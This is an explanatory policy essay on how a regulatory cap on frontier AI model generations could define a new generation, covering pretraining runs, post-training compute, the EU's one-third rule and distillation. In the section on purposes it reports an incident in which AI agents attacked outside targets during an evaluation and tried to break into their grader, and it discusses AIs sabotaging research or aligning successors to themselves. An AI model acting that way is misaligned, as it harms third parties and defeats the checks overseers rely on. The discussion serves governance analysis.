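# What Counts as a New Frontier AI Model Generation Under a Rate Limit

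## What a cap on AI model generations is meant to count

A succession cap is a rule that would limit how fast an AI developer may replace one frontier model with the next. It might allow each developer a set number of new generations a year, or set a minimum interval between generations. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and only a handful of companies build them. Proposals to slow, or "pace", their development multiplied in 2026, when those companies reported that their existing models were doing a growing share of the work on new ones. A cap would give people time to examine each system before it helps to build its successor. Whoever writes such a rule must first define a new generation, and AI development has no ready-made event that marks one.

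### How developers make a frontier model

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a pretraining run, the large first stage of training, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Developers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone.

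Post-training is all training of the same weights after pretraining. Engineers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training used to make fairly light changes to a pretrained model, but it has become a large source of progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the level of capability that developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone.

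During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. They throw most of these away, but they can also start several products from a single checkpoint, or go back to an old one months later and train it further. In distillation, a developer trains one model, often a smaller and cheaper one, on the outputs of another, so abilities pass between models that share no weights. A model's capability can also rise without any change to its weights, if engineers give it better tools or let it compute for longer on each question.

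Release comes late in this sequence. A company usually begins with internal deployment, in which only its own staff use the model, and then releases it through a chatbot or programming interface, or by publishing the weights.

Companies choose the names of their model generations. In November 2026, Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, *AI #195*, noted the arrival of Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google. A customer cannot tell from the ".2" whether the company did a new pretraining run, gave old weights more reinforcement learning or distilled a larger model. Two different OpenAI models share one number, and the Google names, as listed there, have none. Used this way, "generation" reflects naming habits and has no technical definition. Researchers have had the same trouble with related terms. Anderljung and colleagues recommended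 a fresh risk assessment before developers push "large updates" to a deployed model, but added in a footnote that the phrase would need a more precise definition.

### From limiting jumps to pacing the frontier

The ancestor of the succession cap is a rule about the size of steps. Among the safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023 was "avoiding large jumps in capabilities between model generations". They suggested that a standard could define a large jump as a multiple of the compute behind the most compute-intensive model "known to be safe", with an allowance for better algorithms. One way to write this down is

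allowed compute = m × C / e,

where C is the compute of that known-safe model, m is the permitted multiple and e is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since then. Suppose C is 10^26 FLOP, m is 3 and algorithms have become twice as efficient. The next model may then use 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

A limit of this kind leaves the number of steps open. A developer who multiplied compute by only 1.5 each month would end the year at about 130 times the starting point. The words "known to be safe" slow this growth, because the baseline moves up only once somebody has established that the newer model is safe, so the pace depends on how long that takes. A succession cap leaves the size of each step open, so a developer could obey a limit of one generation a year and make that generation enormous. Bounding the rate of growth therefore requires both limits. With at most N generations a year, each at most m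 times the last, growth over the year cannot exceed m^N, so two generations of at most 3 times each would allow a ninefold rise.

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated AI research could advance capabilities faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

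The signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read the statement as a request for mechanisms to use later, with no change of pace now. The statement does not specify a number of models or an interval, and it does not define a generation. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the regulatory climate might explain it. US authorities had just intervened in individual releases. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Officials evidently did not need to define a generation to hold up a release, but they were reacting to what particular systems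 could do. A rule that limits future models needs a definition that works before anyone has seen them.

### The parts of a succession cap

Any cap on model generations has four parts. The counting event, such as the beginning of a large pretraining run or a public release, starts a new generation. The baseline model is the earlier model against which a regulator measures change to decide whether that event has happened. The other two parts are a clock and the party the rule binds.

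The baseline for a new generation is hard to define. Anderljung and colleagues considered regulating only models that exceed the best model already shown to lack dangerous capabilities, but noted that "exceed" has no single meaning. Model A may have used more compute and data than model B, while B has a newer algorithm that matters more. A regulator would have to separate trivial differences from important ones, often using information that the developer regards as secret. The regulator would also have to decide whether to compare a model with the previous version or with the last version that counted as a new generation. If a developer releases ten small updates, each may differ little from the one before, but the cumulative change since the last counted generation could be large.

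Under a limit of two generations per calendar year, a company could release two in late December and two more in early January. A rolling twelve-month window would prevent this but still allow two releases in the same week. Only a minimum interval guarantees time between one model and the next, but the drafter has to specify whether it runs from the end of training, first use inside the company, or release.

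A cap on each developer is weaker than a cap on the whole field. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) described the commercial reason for binding every company: in any week that one holds back, its rivals can release something better. A limit on each company would also leave the field moving quickly. Five companies, each limited to two generations a year and releasing at different times, would still produce a new frontier model about every five weeks.

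### Three purposes and the events they point to

People who want a slower succession want it for different reasons, and the reasons do not select the same event.

One purpose of a cap is to allow time to review each new system. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this, not that training or technical progress halts. If the concern is what the public will do with a model, or what it will do to them, the natural event to count is release. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that laboratories should keep developing at full speed and that the check should come before a model goes on general sale, as it does for new medicines. The comparison with medicines fails in one respect, because a compound in a laboratory does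 not act by itself, whereas a model can act without being released. In the incident that helped persuade Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside targets during an evaluation and tried to break into the grader that was scoring them. Reviewers who care about such cases need the cap to count an event no later than a model's first internal use.

A slower rise in capability is a separate aim. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Under that definition, a regulator would count jumps in what models can do, or in the resources that produce those jumps, and the number of models would hardly matter. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* lists possible targets for regulation, including capability measurements, the division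 of a company's compute, public deployments and the use of AI in research. It does not list a count of generations. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published the record of its pretraining perplexity in November 2026 and proposed it as a pacing measure. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 does as well as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI's measure covers only pretraining, so it does not capture what post-training adds.

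The remaining purpose of a cap is to reduce handovers, the occasions on which one model shapes the next. A model can write its successor's training code, generate the data, grade the answers or run the experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that if systems become capable of fully building their own successors, the ways people secure them, monitor them and shape their behaviour grow much more important. The fear is that a flaw in one model passes into the next, or that a model passes it on deliberately. AI Futures Project wants to delay the point at which AIs could sabotage research and align their successors to themselves, and has suggested a minimum age for any model that helps with AI research. A cap with this purpose should count a model's first use in that research, whether or not the model is released to the public.

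A company might finish pretraining a model in January, start using it for its own research in February, sharply raise its scores with a long round of reinforcement learning in April, and release it to customers in June. The new generation would date to February if the cap counts from first internal use, April if it counts from the capability gain, and June if it counts from release. If the company then sells a small, cheap distilled version in July, a rule that counts releases would count a second generation, even though the small model doesn't advance the frontier. The same rule would not count the large model if the company never released it.

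### What companies and governments have adopted

No publicly reported law, accord or company pledge capped the number of model generations as of the end of November 2026. The closest measure is a waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, outlined five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the 14 days run from the end of each new model's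 training.

A wait acts as a kind of cap. Even if training took no time, a chain in which each model helps build the next could grow by at most 26 models a year under a 14-day wait, about six under a 60-day wait and four under a 90-day wait. The wait limits the length of the chain but not the total number of models, since a company could train several in parallel and let their waits overlap. The length of the wait also means little until someone decides whether an updated version of an old model has to wait again.

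Anthropic's other steps that autumn involved nearly every event that a cap might count. The Straits Times reports that the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Each was a single delay, not a recurring limit. That season's US proposals and agreements do not limit the number of generations either. Amodei credits the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work within a company with the access of an employee. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, which would still let developers release any number of models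 below that ceiling.

### Four tests for a definition

Anderljung and colleagues draw on legal scholarship to list the qualities a definition of regulated AI should have. It should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, and it should cover neither too much nor too little. They add that a developer or regulator should be able to apply it before the model exists. A definition used to cap model generations needs most of these qualities and must also be hard to evade, because a cap gives companies a lasting incentive to pass off a new generation as an old one.

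1. Does it track the purpose? A count of releases can serve public review and still miss every handover that takes place inside a company. A definition fails here if developers can bring about the thing the rule is meant to slow without triggering the event, and also if harmless work triggers it constantly.

2. Can someone outside the development team see the event in time? Anderljung and colleagues preferred features of the development process, such as data, algorithms and compute, to features of the finished model, such as test results, because the former are available in advance. How early is early enough depends on the purpose. For handovers, an inspector has to know before the model starts work on its successor.

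3. Can a developer split it or relabel it? Splitting means dividing one large change into updates that each stay under the line. It can also happen between companies: Anderljung and colleagues noted that one developer could publish the weights of a model just below a compute threshold and another could train it past the threshold. Relabelling is cheaper still, since a company can call a new model an update and keep the old name.

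4. Can a developer predict the answer? Companies plan the compute of a training run carefully, for technical and financial reasons, so they can know beforehand whether they will cross a line drawn in FLOP. They are much less able to forecast a particular capability, which may appear unexpectedly as models grow. Under a rule that counts capability, a company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run and find out only at the end that it had used up the year's allowance.

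## Counting large pretraining runs

Large pretraining runs are the most obvious events to count, because every frontier model comes from at least one. Under this definition, each run begins a generation that includes everything the developer later makes from the resulting weights. A company allowed one generation a year could start one large run and then spend the year fine-tuning, extending and releasing the resulting model.

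### The European Union's definition

The clearest official version of this idea is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. They explain how the Commission will apply the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to "providers", the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market. The Act imposes duties throughout a model's lifecycle, so the Commission had to decide where one model ends and another begins. It takes the lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pretraining run. It treats any later development by the same provider, or on that provider's behalf, as part of the same model, whether this happens before or after the model goes on the market. A provider can therefore fine-tune a model, give it months of reinforcement learning and sell it under a new name without creating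 a new model.

A footnote describes the large pretraining run as the "foundational training run" on a large amount of data that builds a model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning or other enhancements may follow. The footnote gives no figure for "large", though the Commission uses compute figures for other purposes. It treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose, and the Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that pose "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. A succession cap would need a higher figure than 10^23 FLOP, which is typically enough to train a model with a billion weights and is a thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP run that Anderljung and colleagues priced at $100 million or more.

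The Commission deliberately chose a broad meaning of "model". Developers distil models, merge their weights and quantise them (store the weights at lower precision), and these overlapping steps make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The broad meaning does little to weaken the EU's rules, because a provider's duties continue throughout the model's life. Providers must keep its documentation up to date. If it poses systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce the risks continuously, with fuller checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. All these duties still apply when a provider heavily retrains an old model. Under a succession cap, the same broad meaning would let a developer do more work without using up any of its allowance.

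### What the draft would have counted

Three months earlier, the Commission had proposed a definition closer to what a cap needs. Its consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), separated "distinct models" from "model versions". Under the draft, a company created a distinct model by carrying out another large pretraining run or by using enough compute to modify a model it already had.

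The draft had two cutoffs for such modifications, each a third of a classification threshold. They were about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the ordinary duties and about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. The Commission would presume that a modification above the higher cutoff had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. Anything else the company built on the same pretraining run was a version. A distinct model needed its own documentation, summary of training content and systemic-risk assessment. For a version, the company had to update the paperwork and might have to repeat the assessment.

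The Commission dropped a company's modifications to its own model from the final text. The law firm Orrick compared the two documents in *EU Commission* (2025) and summarised the new position as "never a new model", however much the original provider does to the model after the run. The guidelines keep a one-third test, but only for companies that modify another company's model.

Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and, half a year later, another 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning is more than three times the April draft's systemic-risk line, so the company would have two models under that draft but only one under the July text. A cap that copied the EU's wording would count two generations or one, depending on which version it used.

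The Commission warned in its April draft that its focus on the large pretraining run was especially likely to change as the technology developed, but by July it was relying on the run more heavily. It may still reconsider, since it has promised to review the guidelines in light of experience and technical change. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

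### Notice before the run begins

Companies plan large pretraining runs in advance because the computing is expensive and they have to reserve a great many chips for months. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for pretraining GPT-4.5 and puts the training of xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million. Anthropic, for example, had already scheduled its next pretraining run when it postponed the run to January.

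The European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before starting the large pretraining run. If the estimate is over 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the model's compute throughout its life and notify the Commission if the total later exceeds that threshold.

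A provider can make the estimate from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak that the chips achieve on average. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. If they run for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak, the total is about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. For many language models there is also a short cut from the design of the model:

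C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in training. Two trillion weights and 25 trillion tokens give 3 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the hardware figure. The agreement is useful to an inspector, because a company that wanted to understate a run would have to falsify its chip records and its model's size or data in a consistent way. The short cut holds only for dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, and many current models activate only a fraction of their weights at a time.

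The Commission asks for compute estimates to two significant figures and tolerates an error of 30 per cent. That is accurate enough for counting runs, because the exact total matters only when a run is close to the threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to notify it up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover or €15 million.

Each new large run begins a new model in the EU's sense, so these notifications should already give the Commission something like a list of the biggest runs, usually months before the models are usable. No other candidate event gives a regulator so much warning. But the list has gaps, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company might therefore never report a base model that it keeps for its own researchers.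 Notification also does not delay training, which the provider may begin once it has sent the figure.

### How much happens after the run

The early warning is less useful if the pretraining run no longer determines how capable the model will be. In the April 2025 draft, the Commission assumed that pretraining still accounted for the vast majority of the compute in the most advanced models. GPT-5, released that August, suggested that a developer could advance the frontier without increasing pretraining compute.

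Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Until then, OpenAI had used around 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered GPT generation than for the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's figures are outside estimates, and it says the exact numbers are uncertain.

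According to Epoch AI, developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. With these techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. At a ratio of 100 to 1, tripling post-training compute adds about 2 per cent to the total, while tripling pretraining compute nearly triples it. Epoch AI estimated that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining with $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pretraining with $2 million of the older kind.

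OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model the size of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have needed more experiments, data and time than OpenAI had while Anthropic was beating it at coding, so OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. The compute comparison covers only the final training runs. Including the compute for experiments would probably reverse the result, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025.

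Counting large pretraining runs would have handled GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 badly. GPT-4.5 came from an enormous run and would certainly have counted. Yet Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which Anthropic had built on a smaller pretrained model. GPT-5 set a new state of the art, but it would not have counted if the cap had defined "large" as anything near GPT-4.5's compute. A lower threshold would have counted GPT-5 only if OpenAI had pretrained its smaller base model from scratch instead of reusing an older one.

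A release in 2026 added evidence of how long a company can keep building on its existing base models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* lists the five models that preceded it in under a year: GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4. If the headline is right, OpenAI released all five without fully retraining a base. The article does not attribute that description to OpenAI or identify the base under each model. The five may not have shared one, and some may have involved partial retraining. With those reservations, a company limited to one large run a year could have released all five. Each could also have helped to build the next, and the cap would not have slowed that process.

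This weakness may shrink. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that post-training was growing too fast to remain a cheaper way to scale. One estimate had post-training compute rising tenfold every four months, and at such rates tripling it would soon cost about as much as tripling the whole training budget. Epoch AI expected total training compute to start climbing again, and expected GPT-6, then unreleased, to use more than GPT-4.5, though it left open whether the growth would come from pretraining or reinforcement learning. GPT-5.5 fits a return to new base models. *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, from the chip and AI newsletter SemiAnalysis, also fits this pattern. It reported that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems by mid-2026 and was working on a much larger model codenamed "Doug". But even with bigger runs, a count of pretraining runs would still miss what happens between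 them.

### Ways around the count

A count of pretraining runs leaves out post-training, so a developer can get around it without meaning to. A company that wanted to evade the count could go further, and some of the methods are ordinary engineering.

The simplest case is continuing an old run, where engineers load a saved checkpoint and pretrain it further on new data. Suppose the original run took 10^26 FLOP and the company later adds 3 × 10^26. The resulting model has four times the compute of the old one and may be far more capable, but a lawyer could call the new work "subsequent development" of the old model in the Commission's sense. A regulator could answer that 3 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining builds general capabilities and so counts as a foundational run itself. In its April draft, the Commission treated any model from another large pretraining run as distinct, which would have supported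 the regulator, but it left that sentence out of the July text.

EU law may already reward developers for keeping an old base. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, and the Commission applies this grace period throughout their lifecycle. Read literally, a company that builds a new version in 2026 on a base it was selling in early 2025 gets the later deadline, while a company that starts from scratch has to comply at once. To stop developers from avoiding a cap in this way, the cap would have to count any sufficiently large block of pretraining, whatever weights it starts from. The gain from evasion is also limited, because a model of fixed size tends to gain less from each further round of data.

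A developer can escape the fixed size by enlarging the weights. Engineers build a bigger network, use the old model's weights as the starting values for part of it and train from there, so the new model doesn't have to learn everything from scratch. They can also merge models, for instance by averaging the weights of two that share a design. The Commission has a rule for the arithmetic: when a provider combines weights or starts from existing ones, it must include the compute that went into them in the new model's total. Two runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP would thus give a merged model a total of at least 1.2 × 10^26, and the developer could not present it as the product of a small final step. (Distillation is treated more leniently, since the parent model's training compute does not have to be included.)

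Inherited compute is a good measure of whether a model is big, but not of whether it is new. The total never falls, so once a family of models has crossed 10^26 FLOP, every later member is over the threshold, including one that has had only an afternoon of fine-tuning. To avoid counting all of them, a regulator has to measure how much compute the developer has added since the last counted generation. For a chain of updates, it can subtract that generation's total from the current one. When two models are merged, the regulator also has to decide which parent is the baseline. If a company merges a counted base of 2 × 10^26 FLOP with an uncounted one of 6 × 10^25, the sensible figure for new compute is 6 × 10^25, since the counted base has already used part of the company's allowance.

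A company could avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into several medium ones. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it could carry out four runs of 9 × 10^25 in a year and none would count. Four separate medium models are less useful than one model trained with four times the compute, so splitting helps only if the company can merge them or if medium bases are good enough. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate suggests that they might be, since with strong post-training, a base just under the threshold could match an older kind of model trained with several times as much compute. The larger base would benefit from the same techniques, but Epoch AI notes that they take more time and compute to apply to bigger models, which favours the medium base when a company is in a hurry.

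A regulator could lower the threshold, but that would also catch small companies and cheap models that have nothing to do with the frontier. It could also add up all the pretraining compute a developer uses in a year, but it would then have to argue about which runs were research. The Commission's footnote allows for smaller experimental runs before the large one, and a developer would be tempted to call a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP an experiment. The guidelines contain a usable test for this, which lets a provider leave out compute that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory work on more efficient training. If the weights from an experiment end up in a product, the compute used to train them counts. A company could still run a large experiment, learn from it and throw the weights away. The test should probably allow this, because the cap is meant to limit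 new models rather than what developers learn.

Companies can also train several base models in advance. If a limit of one run a year took effect in January, a developer with enough chips could start four runs in December, then post-train and release one base each quarter while using its new allowance for a fifth. Hardware is the main obstacle, since four simultaneous runs need four times as many chips as one, and most companies would prefer to use them all on one bigger model. A stored base also becomes outdated as data and training methods improve, although post-training can refresh much of it. The rule could address stockpiling by requiring companies to declare every large base they hold on the day it takes effect and to count each one against a later year's allowance when they first use it. Inspectors would need to be able to find the weights, which could be hard because weights take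 up far less space than the chips used to train them.

A rate limit has to specify when a run counts. Counting it at the start, as the EU does, gives the earliest warning but does not ensure that finished models are spaced out. If a company trains one model from January to November 2027 and the next, on a much larger cluster, from January to March 2028, the runs start twelve months apart but finish four months apart. A company could also start a run on a few chips to reserve its place and add the rest six months later. The limit needs a rule for failed runs as well. If training goes wrong halfway and the engineers return to an early checkpoint with different data, a strict count would record two runs for one model, while a lenient count would let a company claim to have abandoned runs but keep the weights.

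Counting runs when they end is no easier, because the developer decides when a run ends. A developer could keep a run open for a year, post-train and sell a new checkpoint every two months, and truthfully say that the run was still going.

A compute threshold gives a more definite date for counting a generation than the start or end of a run. The developer would notify the regulator before the run, as providers in the EU already must, and the generation would count once new pretraining compute since the last counted generation passed a fixed amount, such as 10^26 FLOP. Chip records can date that moment to within hours. A resumed run would count again each time it added another 10^26 FLOP, and a run that failed early would not count if the developer deleted the weights. A company could still stop just below the threshold and use its remaining compute for reinforcement learning, which would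 not be counted.

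## Counting post-training updates by the compute they use

A regulator that counts reinforcement learning and other post-training has to decide how much of it turns an old model into a new one. Under the European Commission's threshold, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A succession cap could apply the same test to a developer's updates of its own models.

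### The one-third rule

The AI Act recognises that companies can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but it does not specify how much they have to change. The Commission drew on the EU's general guidance on products, under which an important change to a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. It concluded that a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it uses compute as the indicator of such a change. If M is the compute of the modification and C is the training compute of the original, the test is

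M > C / 3.

If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier can use up to 2 × 10^25 without becoming a provider.

Developers often keep C secret. For a modifier who can't find or estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it doesn't. For the largest models, this fallback is much stricter than the main test. If a model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier who knows that can use up to 10^26 FLOP before reaching the threshold, about thirty times as much as one who doesn't.

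The Commission chose a relative line because training compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of data. Passing the same new text through a model with ten times as many weights costs ten times as much, so a fixed line would catch people who modify large models first. With a relative line the size cancels out. In the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, with P weights and D tokens, a modifier who trains the whole model on d new tokens uses about 6 × P × d, so

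M / C ≈ d / D.

A modifier therefore crosses the threshold after training the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model trained on 25 trillion tokens, that is over 8 trillion, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Estimating compute from token counts doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where much of the compute goes into generating attempts.

The European Commission describes the threshold as high in its public FAQ and expects most fine-tuning to stay below it. A company that crosses it has to document only its own changes and new training data, unless the original model poses systemic risk, in which case the company also takes on the heavier duties. The original developer is exempt, so it matters who made the modification when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. To decide this, the Commission considers who controls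 the weights.

At least one modification appears to far exceed the EU's threshold of a third of the base model's training compute. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor says 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15 per cent is Moonshot's original training, Cursor added about 5.7 times the compute of the base, or seventeen times the threshold. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot described Cursor's earlier work on the same base as "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training". Cursor would have made a new model under the EU's test, but if Moonshot had done the same training itself, the result would still have been Kimi K2.5 under the lifecycle definition.

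There is no reason for a succession cap to keep this distinction. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that whether an altered model is new should not depend on how the alteration came about. Its example is an original provider developing the next version of its model.

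### Splitting a large update into small ones

Suppose a cap applied the one-third test to original developers, and each update over the line counted as a new generation. The regulator would then have to choose the baseline model that supplies C. The obvious choice is the version that the developer started from, including all its earlier training. But a developer could keep each update just under a third of the running total. Total compute would grow by a factor of 4/3 each time, so after n updates it would be

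C × (4/3)^n.

Four uncounted updates would bring total compute to about 3.2 times the original, and five to about 4.2 times. A developer that updated its model monthly could reach 32 times the original in a year without starting a new generation.

The regulator could instead fix the baseline at the last counted generation. Each update would then have to use less than a third of C, so compute would grow linearly, up to C × (1 + n/3) after n updates. That is slower, but twelve updates could still multiply the compute by almost five. To stop developers from avoiding the limit by splitting updates, the regulator has to compare the total compute of all the updates with the fixed baseline. If the first update used 20 per cent of C and the second used 10 per cent, a third update of 5 per cent would take the total past a third of C and start a new generation.

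The table shows the largest total compute a developer could reach without starting a new generation, as a multiple of the last counted generation's compute.

| Number of updates | Each compared with the latest version | Each compared with the last counted generation | All added together and compared with the last counted generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
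| 5 | 4.21 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 5.00 | 1.33 |

Besides splitting updates, a developer can exploit the baseline by making one huge update. If that update counts as only one generation, a developer limited to one a year will save up compute to make it as large as possible. The regulator could instead count a generation each time total compute grows by another factor of 4/3. With N generations allowed a year, compute could then grow by at most (4/3)^(N+1), which is 2.4 times for an allowance of two. The same rule would count the hundredfold step that OpenAI used to take between whole-numbered GPT models as sixteen generations. Using it would mean giving up the everyday meaning of "generation" and, in effect, capping the growth of compute.

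A drawback of adding up every update is that the total includes training that makes a model safer. A developer that has used 32 per cent of C since the last counted generation and then finds a dangerous flaw would have to use some of its remaining allowance to fix it with a large round of training. The rule could exclude repairs that outside testers confirm have not raised the model's abilities, but this would bring back the testing that a compute rule was supposed to avoid.

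Measurement error also matters more here than it did for large pretraining runs, because the 30 per cent error that the Commission tolerates is nearly as large as the one-third threshold. A provider that overstated the baseline and understated the later updates by the full margin could add about 62 per cent of the baseline's true compute before its reported figures reached a third. The Commission expects each estimate to reflect the provider's best judgement, so a company may not deliberately skew its estimates this way, but an inspector would struggle to prove that it had. A cap could require the developer to use the same method for the baseline and the updates, so that most errors cancel in the ratio.

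### What counts as training compute

A cumulative total depends on which compute is counted. As a general rule, the Commission asks providers of the largest models to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, especially compute that directly updates the weights. They don't have to count testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), or the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore use a great deal of compute to train a better reward model, and the total for the model that learned from it would leave that compute out.

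Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. If the data is not public, the Commission requires providers to count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for data they discard. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Providers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data can be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A company could therefore lower its total by publishing a dataset it generated, although its rivals could then use the data too.

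Distillation makes the biggest difference to the total. A provider must count the compute used to generate synthetic data for training the smaller "student" model, but it may leave out the compute that trained the "parent". Suppose a dense parent with two trillion weights took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens with it takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per weight for each token. Training a student with 100 billion weights on those tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's counted compute is therefore 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1.5 per cent of the parent's. Even if the developer generates ten trillion tokens and keeps only one trillion, the figure rises only to about 14 per cent.

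The one-third test doesn't apply to a student model trained from random weights, because the student isn't a modification of another model. Its own training run is also too small to reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Hacker and Holweg proposed in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a model distilled from one above a compute threshold should be presumed to have the same capabilities, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This would suit a rule that decides which models need safety checks. Under a cap on generations, it would work better to assign a student to its parent's generation. A company could then sell cheap versions of a counted model without using up more of its cap. If the parent hadn't been counted, the student's release would make the parent count.

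Distillation also gives developers a new way to split an update. A developer could make five copies of a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train and give each copy 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning in a different skill, which is less than a third of the original model's compute. If the developer merged the copies' weights, the Commission's rules would require it to add up the compute of all five. If it instead distilled their skills back into the original model, it could leave out the 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the copies and count only the compute used for distillation.

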